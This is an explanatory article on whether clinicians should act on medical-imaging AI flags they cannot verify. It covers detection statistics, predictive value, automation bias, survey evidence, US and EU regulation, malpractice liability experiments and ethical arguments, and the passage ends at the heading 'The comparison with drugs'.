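# Acting on AI Findings That Clinicians Cannot Verify: Explanation, Evidence and Risk

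## What an AI flag is and how a clinician can check it

An AI flag is an output from a medical AI system that marks a scan or a patient for possible disease. Some flags include a location, such as an outline on a CT scan, while others are only a number. In radiology, the system often works as an additional reader alongside the doctor who writes the report. Clinicians normally want to verify a flag before they act on it, which means checking it against something other than the AI's own output. This is hard when the radiologist sees nothing convincing at the marked spot, or when no spot is marked. Developers often supply an explanation, which is information intended to show why the system produced the flag. People in medicine, law, ethics and computer science disagree about how far clinicians should act on flags they cannot verify, and how much an explanation helps them decide.

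*Neural Networks for Detection of Subtle Epilepsy Lesions in MRI* (Ripart, 2026) describes a 14-year-old girl with epilepsy at the Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne. Radiologists had found nothing abnormal on her three MRI scans. Software from the Multicentre Epilepsy Lesion Detection project (MELD) marked a spot in her right frontal lobe, and a PET scan, which shows how actively tissue uses sugar, supported the finding. Surgeons removed the area, which contained a focal cortical dysplasia, a small patch of malformed brain tissue that can cause seizures. Six months later she was free of seizures and off medication.

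Doctors who receive a flag like this one can operate, test further, continue medication and monitor the patient, or dismiss the flag as an error. Each option can go wrong. Surgery cures around 65% of patients with this malformation, according to *Detection of epileptogenic focal cortical dysplasia using graph neural networks*, by Ripart, Spitzer and colleagues. Having epilepsy for longer is associated with poorer outcomes, so delay can harm patients. But operating in the wrong place removes healthy brain tissue and leaves the seizures unchanged.

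The Melbourne case is also a success that the tool's developers selected for a talk, and other results are less favourable. *The utility of multicentre epilepsy lesion detection (MELD) algorithm* followed children with drug-resistant epilepsy and apparently normal MRI scans. The software marked an area of the scan in half of them. Sixteen of the children had surgery, but only one had a marked area that coincided with the tissue surgeons removed, and that child became seizure-free.

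### Three kinds of flag

Sometimes the AI marks a lesion that the radiologist can see once it is pointed out. Liver tumours on CT, for example, can be small or obscured by cirrhosis or fatty liver, and in a patient with cancer elsewhere the doctor may be focused on the original tumour, as New Vision's *Chinese AI diagnosis detects 15 missed liver cancer cases in clinical trial* (2026) explains. The trial it reports, *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis*, added an AI reader called LiON to the routine care of 10,333 patients. Radiologists and AI together found 51 lesions that the radiologists had at first overlooked, 15 of them malignant, and radiologists amended 37 reports. A radiologist who amends a report has presumably looked at the lesion and agreed, so the AI's reasons hardly matter once the doctor is acting on a lesion that is visible on the scan.

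Other flags mark something doubtful. Ripart and colleagues describe three patients with brain lesions that five expert readers had all missed. MELD Graph, the newer version of the software, marked these lesions, but with confidence scores of only 7% to 45%. A neuroradiologist shown such a mark may see a slight thickening of the cortex or just ordinary variation. Low scores are of limited help because, across the test data, scores differed from the observed accuracy by about ten percentage points on average, which is more than the 7% score itself.

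In the remaining case, the clinician has no visible finding to check. *AI-Guided MRI Cut Delayed Breast Cancer Detection After Normal Mammograms* (Shroff, 2026) describes a tool that produces a risk score for cancers the mammogram may have missed. The radiologist has already read the image as normal, and the score does not show where to look again.

Whether a lesion is clearly visible or doubtful depends on who reads the scan. *Enabling earlier detection of spinal lesions in CT imaging with artificial intelligence* (Fritzsche, Kara-Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed earlier CT scans of patients later diagnosed with malignant spinal lesions. In 37 patients, the AI marked the right lesion on a scan whose report had not mentioned it. One radiologist, reading those scans without the AI, found 25 of the lesions clearly visible and could not identify the other 12. A more experienced reader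 might well have divided them differently. The AI also marked benign or degenerative changes in another 25 patients. All the authors work for the company that makes the tool, and because every patient was later diagnosed with malignant lesions, the study cannot show how often the tool would flag a healthy spine.

### Four ways of checking a flag

The easiest check is to look at the image again. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared AI outputs with radiologists' reports on 650 examinations and found at least one discrepancy in 546 of them. A thoracic radiologist who reviewed the discrepancies agreed with the original report in all but two examinations. This suggests that a second look can rule out many unhelpful flags. However, a reviewer who cannot see a lesion will agree with a report that omits it, even if the lesion is there.

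For focal cortical dysplasia that limit is severe. *Pipeline evaluation of a state-of-the-art AI algorithm* cites a benchmark in which experts detected only 49% of these lesions on MRI. Suppose that 100 flags have an even chance of being right, that an expert sees about half of the real lesions, and that the expert never sees one that is absent. The expert will confirm about 25 flags. Among the 75 that remain, about 25 are still real, or one in three. Not seeing the lesion has lowered the probability from 50% to 33%, which is a long way from ruling it out. (A mark that directs the eye should help the expert do better than this, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.)

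A confirmatory test adds new information. It may be a biopsy or another scan, such as PET or MRI. In epilepsy it may mean placing electrodes inside the brain to record where seizures begin. Ripart's slides include a child in Bristol who had 20 seizures a day and a normal MRI. Doctors implanted electrodes and used heat to destroy a small amount of tissue. The seizures stopped for the following month, and the doctors then planned a full operation. Such tests carry risks and take time. They also rarely settle the question completely, because proof of a dysplasia comes from examining the tissue under a microscope after surgery. Emma Macdonald-Laurs, a neurologist at the Melbourne hospital, told the newspaper Neos Kosmos that no child has surgery unless the team is "absolutely certain". Around a third of operations for this condition do not cure the patient, so "certain" here must mean that the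 available tests agree.

Clinicians can also check whether the flag fits what they already know about the patient. In the Bristol case, the mark matched the results of video telemetry, in which staff film seizures while recording the brain's electrical activity. Such agreement is informative because a stray mark could have landed almost anywhere. Sometimes doctors have little to compare the flag with. A four-year-old in Tashkent, also in Ripart's slides, had unclear electrical recordings and seizures whose outward signs did not point to any one part of the brain, so the doctors relied on a neuroradiologist's second look. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, also warns that clinicians may scrutinise an AI output less thoroughly when it reinforces what they already suspect. Agreement is stronger evidence if the doctors wrote down their own view of the likely location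 before they saw the mark.

The system's record on similar patients is the only check available before anyone looks at this patient. It comes from validation, which measures how often the system is right on patients it was not trained on. A good record can justify taking a flag seriously even when the image shows nothing. When the system gives only a risk score, the record may be all the clinician has to judge it by until a further test comes back. The record gives a probability for a group, so its usefulness depends on how closely the patient resembles that group.

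### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Four quantities describe such a record. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged. Prevalence is the share of the whole group who have the disease. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and it matters most to a doctor with a flagged patient.

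The table shows 1,000 invented patients, 20 of whom have the disease (a prevalence of 2%). The imaginary system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flagged patients are ill, so the positive predictive value is about 16%, even though "90% accurate" would be a fair description of the system. The healthy group is so much larger that a tenth of it outnumbers nearly all of the sick. In general:

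positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If the same software is used in a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it will correctly flag 180 of them and mistakenly flag 80 healthy patients. The positive predictive value rises to 69%.

Real systems behave in the same way. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* gives counts for three tools that look for bleeding on brain CT. One of them processed 1,071 scans, of which 283 showed a bleed or related abnormality. It correctly flagged 264 of these and wrongly flagged 60 other scans, giving a sensitivity of 93% and a positive predictive value of 81%. At a prevalence of 2%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only one flag in five would be correct.

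Clinicians therefore need to know which patients a published figure came from. Ripart and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 67% for MELD Graph, but they calculated it from marks in 260 patients who all had a dysplasia. In an ordinary epilepsy clinic, where many patients have seizures for other reasons, the share of correct marks would be lower. The software's specificity was 60%, so it marked something in four out of ten people without the disease. Its sensitivity was 70% overall and 64% (51 of 80) among the patients with most to gain, those whose MRI scans radiologists had called normal.

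Performance can also change from one hospital to another. At three hospitals that had contributed no training data, MELD Graph had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 56%. Those results relied on a statistical adjustment for differences between scanners, which requires at least 20 scans from the same machine. Without the adjustment, specificity fell to 39%. Older tools have done worse in independent tests. The review *AI in epilepsy neuroimaging* describes a comparison of three dysplasia detectors using the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored 0.06, 0.13 and 0.35, with the highest score going to MELD Graph's predecessor.

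### Why clinicians cannot read the reasons off the network

Inspecting most current imaging tools does not reveal why they flagged a patient, because they are deep neural networks. Such a network processes the image through many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called parameters, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's errors, and nobody assigns a meaning to any individual parameter.

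MELD Graph is hard to understand more because of its size and the way its parameters interact than because of secrecy. It is free to download, so anyone can print out its parameters. But the network takes in 34 measurements at each of 163,842 points on the surface of the brain, more than five million numbers per patient, and the effect of any one parameter depends on the others and on the scan. A neurosurgeon therefore cannot learn from a list of parameters why the software marked the right frontal lobe. In *Beyond Explainability*, an essay on medical ethics, Hackstadt concludes that there is "no way to know" how such a model reached a prediction. That is too strong, because researchers can alter the input and observe how the output changes, although the reasons are not written down anywhere in a form that a person could read.

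One of two broad responses is to use a model simple enough to follow from the start. *Unveiling the black box* (Muhammad and Bendechache, 2024) calls this intrinsic explanation and gives rule-based models and decision trees as examples. A decision tree works like a flowchart. It might check whether a nodule is larger than a certain size, then whether the patient smokes, and raise a flag if both are true. The path through the chart is the complete reason for the output, so a doctor can point to any step they think is wrong for this patient.

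The alternative is to keep the complex network and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate calculation produces afterwards. In imaging, this is often a heatmap, a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of the image most influenced the output. The explanation may not be faithful, meaning it may not show what actually drove the output. Hackstadt points out that it can never match the network completely, because it would then be as complicated as the network itself.

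MELD Graph falls somewhere in between. Its developers chose inputs that neuroradiologists already use, such as cortical thickness and the sharpness of the boundary between grey and white matter, and its report lists which of these counted most towards each flag. In one patient, the software gave a flag 93% confidence, and the report showed a blurred boundary and a thickened cortex, both of which a radiologist can look for. But a deep network still turns these measurements into the flag, and the developers acknowledge that fixing the inputs in advance limits what the network can learn.

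Neither type of explanation verifies the finding. A heatmap can accurately reflect how a network reached a wrong answer. It may still help the radiologist check the finding indirectly, by suggesting where to look or which test to order. When the AI gives a risk score for a scan that looks normal, the radiologist may not have even that help.

### Overreliance and underreliance

AHRQ calls the clinician who reviews AI outputs the "final filter", and notes that this arrangement assumes people are consistent reviewers, which they often are not. Overreliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. In the table above, a doctor who treats all 116 flagged patients overrelies on the system 98 times, and one who ignores every flag underrelies on it 18 times. A doctor who is reassured by the absence of a flag for the two sick patients the system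 missed is also overrelying on it.

AHRQ uses the related term automation bias for a general tendency to rely too much on automated systems, particularly under time pressure or a heavy workload. It also describes complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it is usually right. If so, errors could be harder to catch in a more accurate system.

Both definitions depend on whether the advice turned out to be correct, which the doctor does not know at the time. A neurosurgeon who declines to operate on a lesion that the AI flagged with a 7% confidence score has decided sensibly, but the decision counts as underreliance if the lesion later proves to be real. Researchers can count such errors in experiments because they already know the diagnosis. A high count shows that doctors and AI work badly together, but it does not by itself show that any one doctor reasoned poorly.

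## Surveys, legal texts and liability studies: who asks for an explanation

Doctors and patients surveyed about diagnostic AI mostly want an explanation with each output. US and EU laws include related requirements, but these are weaker than they first appear for software that finds lesions on scans. Malpractice law adds separate pressure because a doctor who rejects an AI flag may later have to defend that choice in court.

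### What doctors ask for

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 people it describes as physicians. Of these, 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis, and 64% agreed strongly. The group was less expert than the description suggests, since 15% were medical students, only about four people worked in radiology, and 63% disagreed that they had experience with AI-based diagnosis. With so few respondents, the share of similar doctors who agree that explanation is important could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 95%.

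In the more informative part of the survey, participants looked at chest X-rays with an AI diagnosis and rated how much they liked eight kinds of explanation, as well as having no explanation. The eight were a heatmap, a bounding box (a rectangle drawn around the suspected disease), a short written report of the kind radiologists produce, a conversation with a chatbot, and four combinations of these. The table gives some of the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is better.

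| Display | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |
| Report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Bounding box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Chatbot | 3.67 | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |

Heatmaps scored worse than no explanation on every measure except completeness. Most research on explaining medical images concerns visual methods such as heatmaps, so developers may be meeting the demand for explanations with something doctors do not want.

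The favourite display, a box with a report, shows the doctor where to look and what to look for. That helps with verification, but it does not show why the network reached its diagnosis. It could hardly have done so in this survey, because the researchers assembled some of the displays from separate datasets and published methods rather than taking them all from a single working system. One of the paper's illustrations pairs an AI diagnosis of atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) with a report that describes a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) and never mentions atelectasis. An attentive doctor would notice the mismatch and distrust the diagnosis, which is useful, but would learn nothing about why the network made it. Many doctors who say they want an explanation may mean that they want help checking the finding.

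Wagner and Schlippe also tested what happened when the AI was wrong. Participants saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each display, and across all displays half of the participants trusted the incorrect ones. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. Even with the box and report, 32% of the participants' diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. These figures probably overstate the danger in a hospital, because doctors would stop using a tool that was wrong half the time. Some of the errors may also have occurred because the X-rays were difficult and few of the participants read them professionally. Still, the people who asked for explanations were often misled while looking at them, so their preference is poor evidence that explanations protect doctors from overreliance. Reader experiments that measure accuracy directly provide better evidence on that question.

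A second survey is weaker. Seitenov, Bekbussinova and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Explainable AI Improve Trust and Transparency in Medical Diagnosis Systems*, questioned 30 students of medicine, dentistry and pharmacy, recruited through convenience sampling and word of mouth. The statement "I trust AI more with explanations" averaged 4.47 out of 5, but the students gave general opinions and did not judge any diagnoses. Two of the paper's tables also conflict. In one, 24 of the 30 students gave the top score of 5 to the statement that explanations help them understand. The other gives that statement an average of 4.07 and a lowest score of 3. With 24 scores of 5 and none below 3, the average would be at least 4.6, so at least one of the tables is wrong.

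### Patients, and what a stated preference can show

Patients gave similar answers in a much larger survey. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), Felix Busch and colleagues surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. About 70% preferred explainable AI, and about 73% preferred physicians to lead the decision, even if this made the result slightly less accurate.

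That wording is an improvement on the doctors' survey because it asks patients to give up some accuracy for an explanation. People can easily agree that explanations are important when they don't have to give up anything for them. In Seitenov and colleagues' survey of students, the statement that transparency is more important than speed, which did involve a trade-off, had one of the two lowest averages (3.73). But "slightly" leaves each patient to imagine how much accuracy would be lost. Suppose an explainable version of MELD Graph, the epilepsy software, had a detection rate five percentage points lower for lesions in scans that radiologists had called normal. It would miss the lesions of four more of the 80 such patients in its test data. A patient who knew that might answer differently, especially one who had already waited years for a diagnosis.

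Surveys can show whether doctors are likely to use a tool and what they feel is missing from it. The rating of 1.85 for the completeness of an unexplained diagnosis suggests that doctors would be reluctant to act on one. But a survey cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, because the respondents cannot know what happened inside the network. It also cannot show that doctors decide better with the explanation than without it. Patients may also want an explanation for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as taking part in the decision, and an accuracy study would not settle whether they are entitled to one.

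### The American exemption for software that doctors can review

The US Congress made the possibility of review a legal test in 2016. The 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices. The text is now in U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

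- **Input:** its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as an electrocardiograph.
- **Medical information:** it displays, analyses or prints information about a patient or general medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
- **Recommendations:** it supports or advises a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
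- **Independent review:** it enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

Explaining a lesion detector's recommendations does not exempt it from device regulation. Software must meet four conditions to be exempt. The independent-review condition requires that doctors can see why the software recommends something, but a lesion detector fails the condition on inputs, because the statute withholds the exemption from any function "intended to acquire, process, or analyze a medical image". FDA's guidance for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), applies this to computer-aided detection in general and to software that determines the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule.

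A lesion detector is therefore regulated as a device whether or not anyone can explain its outputs, and the independent-review condition does not require its developer to explain them. The same is true of software that calculates a cancer risk score from a normal-looking mammogram. The FDA mainly assesses whether such products are safe and effective, and a developer can show this largely with evidence of performance.

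The regulation is less clear when a detector's flag is passed to a second program. The FDA counts a radiologist's written report as medical information, along with a summary of what legally marketed computer-aided detection (CAD) software found, such as "twelve CAD annotations are present". A second program could use that summary to recommend a next step without processing the image. If it met the other conditions, it would fall outside device regulation. The doctor using it would then need to know that the recommendation rested partly on an AI flag that perhaps nobody had verified.

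### What counts as reviewing the basis

For software that might qualify, the FDA recommends that developers tell the professional who the intended users and patients are and what information the software needs. Developers should also describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, including its general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. The output should flag anything unusual in the individual patient's data, such as missing or corrupted values. These recommendations are not binding, and developers can use another approach if it also makes independent review possible.

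Much of this is the system's record on other patients, which does not explain why the software made this recommendation for this patient. The FDA adds that a clear understanding of how the logic applied to the patient will help, and gives the example of matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. Rule-based software can show this easily, but for a deep neural network, which cannot, the developer can still supply the validation results and a description of the training data.

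The FDA has not ruled out complex models. At a public briefing in March 2026, recorded in the agency's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA official Aneesh Deoras answered a question about large language models. Deoras said that such software may meet the condition if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis of its recommendations, but that the FDA has no specific advice on what usability testing would show this. A fluent written justification might satisfy a reader without being faithful, and the guidance gives developers no test for faithfulness.

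### The January 2026 changes and urgent decisions

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January. Congress had not changed the four conditions, so the revision concerns only how the agency interprets and enforces them.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software had to offer a list of options to count as making recommendations. The FDA still reads the law that way, but it no longer intends to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A single risk score can qualify if the software does not calculate it from an image. The law firm Covington points out that the agency has not defined "clinically appropriate".

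The FDA's treatment of urgent decisions is more relevant to explanation. In 2022, the agency held that software for time-critical decisions did not count as merely supporting a professional's judgement. It now considers urgency under the independent-review condition, because a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Covington thinks this answers a complaint that the statute did not support the old reading, but leaves the agency's overall approach unchanged.

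The new reasoning is still better, because it takes into account that an explanation is only useful to someone with time to read it. In one of the FDA's examples, the agency will not enforce device rules against a program that predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains a device. Software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis is also a device, even when it works only from medical records. Deoras said at the briefing that some predictions of harm within 24 hours pass the test, but the FDA has not said which.

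In imaging, this reasoning would apply differently to the brain-bleed detectors described earlier and to MELD Graph. An emergency doctor may have minutes to respond to a suspected bleed, and must depend on a quick look at the scan and the software's track record. An epilepsy team can spend weeks comparing an area the software marked with other test results. An explanation that takes half an hour to study could be worthwhile for the epilepsy team but useless in the emergency department.

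The FDA justifies its position by pointing to automation bias, which it says is worse in urgent situations. The law firm Cooley notes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the agency has moved its reference to automation bias to the independent-review condition. The FDA's account of the bias is plausible, but its only supporting reference is a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. That is weak support for a rule about clinicians, particularly when newer experiments have tested doctors working with AI.

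Covington also criticises the guidance for not addressing AI. The guidance does briefly mention AI techniques, as one of the methods a developer might summarise, but it gives developers of neural networks little help in deciding how much explanation is enough.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU comes closer to requiring that lesion detectors come with some explanation. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under a law listed in the Act's Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. It can also be high-risk because it serves a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education or policing. Software that informs diagnosis usually needs an outside assessment under EU device law, so most commercial lesion detectors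 will be high-risk through Annex I.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that deployers, such as hospitals, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations and the circumstances that could lead to risks. They must also describe, "where applicable", any ability of the system to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Because of that qualifier, a developer whose detector produces no explanation for individual patients can arguably still comply by giving good information about how well it performs and how to interpret its output.

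Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and decide to disregard it. This protects a radiologist's freedom to reject a flag but gives no guidance on when rejecting one would be wise. A radiologist who sees nothing at the marked spot may be free to override the AI but have no good basis for doing so.

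*Article 86*, published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk and headed "Right to explanation of individual decision-making", lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, which includes some healthcare uses, such as emergency patient triage and eligibility for public health services, but not lesion detection. A patient whose surgeon operates because of an AI mark therefore has no right to an explanation under Article 86 if the software is high-risk only as a medical device. Even where the right applies, it concerns the AI's part in the decision, so a hospital could probably satisfy it without describing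 the inside of the network.

A further limit, noted by the research project AlgoSoc, is that Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. The main alternative is the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to information about the logic behind certain decisions based solely on automated processing. A doctor who examines the patient and weighs the flag will normally keep the decision outside this rule. In a 2023 case on credit scoring, however, the EU's Court of Justice treated a score as an automated decision because lenders drew on it so heavily. A hospital that routinely acted on every flag might come closer to that situation. National laws on consent to treatment also give patients rights to information, whether or not AI is involved.

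### Dates in the 2026 amendment

None of the high-risk duties applies to a lesion detector yet. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on an amending law on 16 June 2026, and the law firm Cooley dates the final adoption to 29 June. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. It postpones the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for medical devices and other Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators gave the late arrival of technical standards as a main reason.

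Many detectors could remain outside the rules for longer. If a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. A developer that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hospital could therefore have two similar detectors in 2029, only one of which has to meet Articles 13 and 14.

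The amendment could also reduce the duties themselves. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where developers need not meet particular requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, because product law already gives equal or better protection. Legislators moved machinery out of the part of Annex I to which these requirements apply directly, but they left medical devices in it. How much explanation EU law will eventually require for a lesion detector therefore depends partly on decisions the Commission has not yet made.

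Developers and deployers already have a milder duty to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, though they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital could meet part of this duty by teaching radiologists what a positive predictive value means for the software they use.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with AI

Rules on devices apply mainly to developers and hospitals. An individual doctor is more likely to worry about a malpractice claim, in which a patient argues that the doctor's care fell below the expected standard and caused harm. Who should be blamed is both a moral and a legal question, but experiments can at least show whom members of the public tend to blame.

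Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (NEJM AI, 2025). They gave 1,334 US adults a written account of a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed finding. The finding was a brain bleed for about half the participants and lung cancer for the rest. The researchers varied what the account said about AI, and participants judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

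| What the account said about AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI also missed the finding | 50% | 64% |
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI flagged the finding | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but jurors judged it considerably more harshly when the AI had caught the finding. It helped the radiologist little if the AI had missed the finding too, since the small differences between the top two rows could easily be due to chance. Using AI can therefore increase the legal risk of a miss, and a radiologist who expects jurors to reason this way has a motive to act on flags even when the image looks normal.

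The easiest way to act on a finding is usually to order another test. Suppose a clinic uses the imaginary system from the earlier table, which flags 116 of 1,000 patients, 18 of them correctly. A doctor who fears being sued over any of the 18 may send all 116 for a confirmatory test, and 98 healthy people will be tested without benefit. That could be good medicine if the test is a quick ultrasound scan, but it is much harder to defend if the test involves placing electrodes in the brain. Fear of a lawsuit may encourage testing in both cases, because a patient whose disease was missed has an obvious complaint and most of the 98 others do not.

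Information about the AI's error rate can soften the effect. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues told some participants how often the AI was wrong, which tended to make them more lenient towards the radiologist. A low positive predictive value gives a doctor a reason laypeople can understand for rejecting a flag. Hospitals that measure this value for their own patients would have it available if a case came to court.

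However, the disease was present in every version of the experiment, so no participant judged a doctor who had trusted a false flag and removed healthy tissue. The risk of liability for that mistake could push doctors to ignore the flag. The usual legal standard is what a reasonable doctor would have done, and expert witnesses normally address this by describing accepted practice. In most fields, operating on a lesion that no human reader can see departs from accepted practice. A surgeon who does so and harms the patient has to defend an unusual decision, while one who declines can point to what colleagues would have done.

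An older experiment suggests that jurors may be less conservative than this reasoning implies. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose patient was harmed. The physician had accepted or rejected an AI's advice to give standard or non-standard care. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting it. When the AI recommended non-standard care, rejecting its advice gave no comparable protection. On this evidence, a doctor who rejects an AI's advice in favour of standard care cannot count on a jury's sympathy, although expert testimony in a real trial might restore some of the advantage of following standard care.

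Participants in both experiments read a short text and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together, and many claims settle before reaching a jury. Countries without civil juries may show different patterns. Neither study varied whether the AI gave an explanation, so neither shows whether one would help or hurt the doctor. An explanation could provide a documented reason for rejecting a flag, for instance if a heatmap pointed to a metal clip outside the body. It could also make a missed cancer look worse, because the patient's lawyer could show the jury the box the AI drew around the tumour and the sentence describing it.

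## Ethical arguments for and against acting without an explanation

A doctor can comply with the law and still treat a patient badly, so legal duties do not settle whether it is right to act on an unexplained AI finding. Some philosophers hold that doctors owe patients an explanation, or that nobody can take responsibility for a decision without one. Others reply that evidence of reliability is enough, as it is for many drugs. The two sides often mean different kinds of explanation. For example, a surgeon may be able to explain why an operation makes sense but not why the software marked a particular spot.

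### What doctors owe their patients

The philosopher Berman Chan argues that doctors should generally avoid opaque AI even when it is reliable. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Doctors have a duty to care for patients effectively and to respect their dignity and autonomy.
2. Such care requires a doctor to be able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment.
3. A doctor who takes a diagnosis or recommendation from an opaque system cannot explain it.
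4. Doctors should therefore not rely on opaque systems in ordinary care.

Chan supports the second premise partly on practical grounds. A patient who does not understand an upsetting diagnosis may refuse to believe it and go without treatment. A patient with bad side effects is more likely to continue treatment if the doctor can say why it is worth it. Chan also thinks an informative answer treats the patient with dignity, which matters even if it changes nothing medically.

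There are two exceptions. Doctors may use opaque AI if they can independently confirm its suggestions, as when a radiologist can see a liver tumour once the software has pointed it out. They may also use it for patients in desperate situations, who have little to lose by going without an explanation, as long as the patient consents and the case meets criteria like those for experimental therapies.

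A child who has 20 seizures a day may well be in dire straits, with little to lose from a missing explanation, but an operation could still remove healthy brain tissue. Chan's second exception therefore fits a PET scan easily, implanted electrodes less easily, and surgery hardly at all unless other evidence agrees with the mark.

The best reply to Chan is that the third premise treats the software's output and the doctor's decision as the same thing. In the Melbourne case, nobody could say exactly why the network had marked the girl's right frontal lobe, but her doctors could still tell the family that a PET scan supported the finding and that surgery cures around 65% of patients with this malformation. Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue similarly in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that when AI ranks treatments, doctors need to explain what the options would mean for the patient, and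 can do so without explaining the algorithm.

Chan's objection is stronger against software that recommends treatments than against software that flags lesions. If a program advised a woman with breast cancer to have both breasts removed, and no doctor could say why this was better than a smaller operation, she would have little basis for choosing. When software flags a lesion, less is left unexplained, because doctors already know why they treat the disease, although they may lack a good reason to think that this patient has it.

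### Taking responsibility for a decision

Another argument for requiring explanations is that acting without one leaves nobody responsible for the decision, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. The argument assumes that people take responsibility for a decision by standing behind their reasons and answering for them if things go wrong. On this view, a doctor who follows an unexplained flag cannot answer for the decision because they do not know the reasons for the flag, and the software cannot answer for it either.

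Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors are already responsible for how they use MRI scanners, although few could fully explain how one works. They understand the machine well enough to be in control of it. Chan answers that a doctor reading an MRI scan knows what in the image led to the diagnosis, such as a tumour in the abdomen. This seems right, because a scanner produces a picture for the doctor to interpret, whereas an AI flag is already an interpretation.

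A better reply is that a good track record is itself a reason. Suppose a radiologist orders an ultrasound because one in six such flags has turned out to be cancer. The radiologist can state this reason, and colleagues can criticise it, for instance by pointing out that the figure came from a different group of patients. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, object that a track record is a general argument that does not apply to a specific disagreement. A track record cannot show that this patient has cancer, but doctors often have to act on probabilities, and they can take responsibility for choosing a sensible action when the chance of cancer is one in six.

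Doctors may also bear too much responsibility. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst on ultrasound, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Following the flag could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and justifying not doing a biopsy, and the patient may be harmed if the AI was right. Toro-Tobon argues that keeping a clinician "in the loop" shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. A fairer division would hold developers responsible for the performance they report, hospitals for checking it on their own patients, and doctors for how they respond to a flag given those figures.

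### The comparison with drugs

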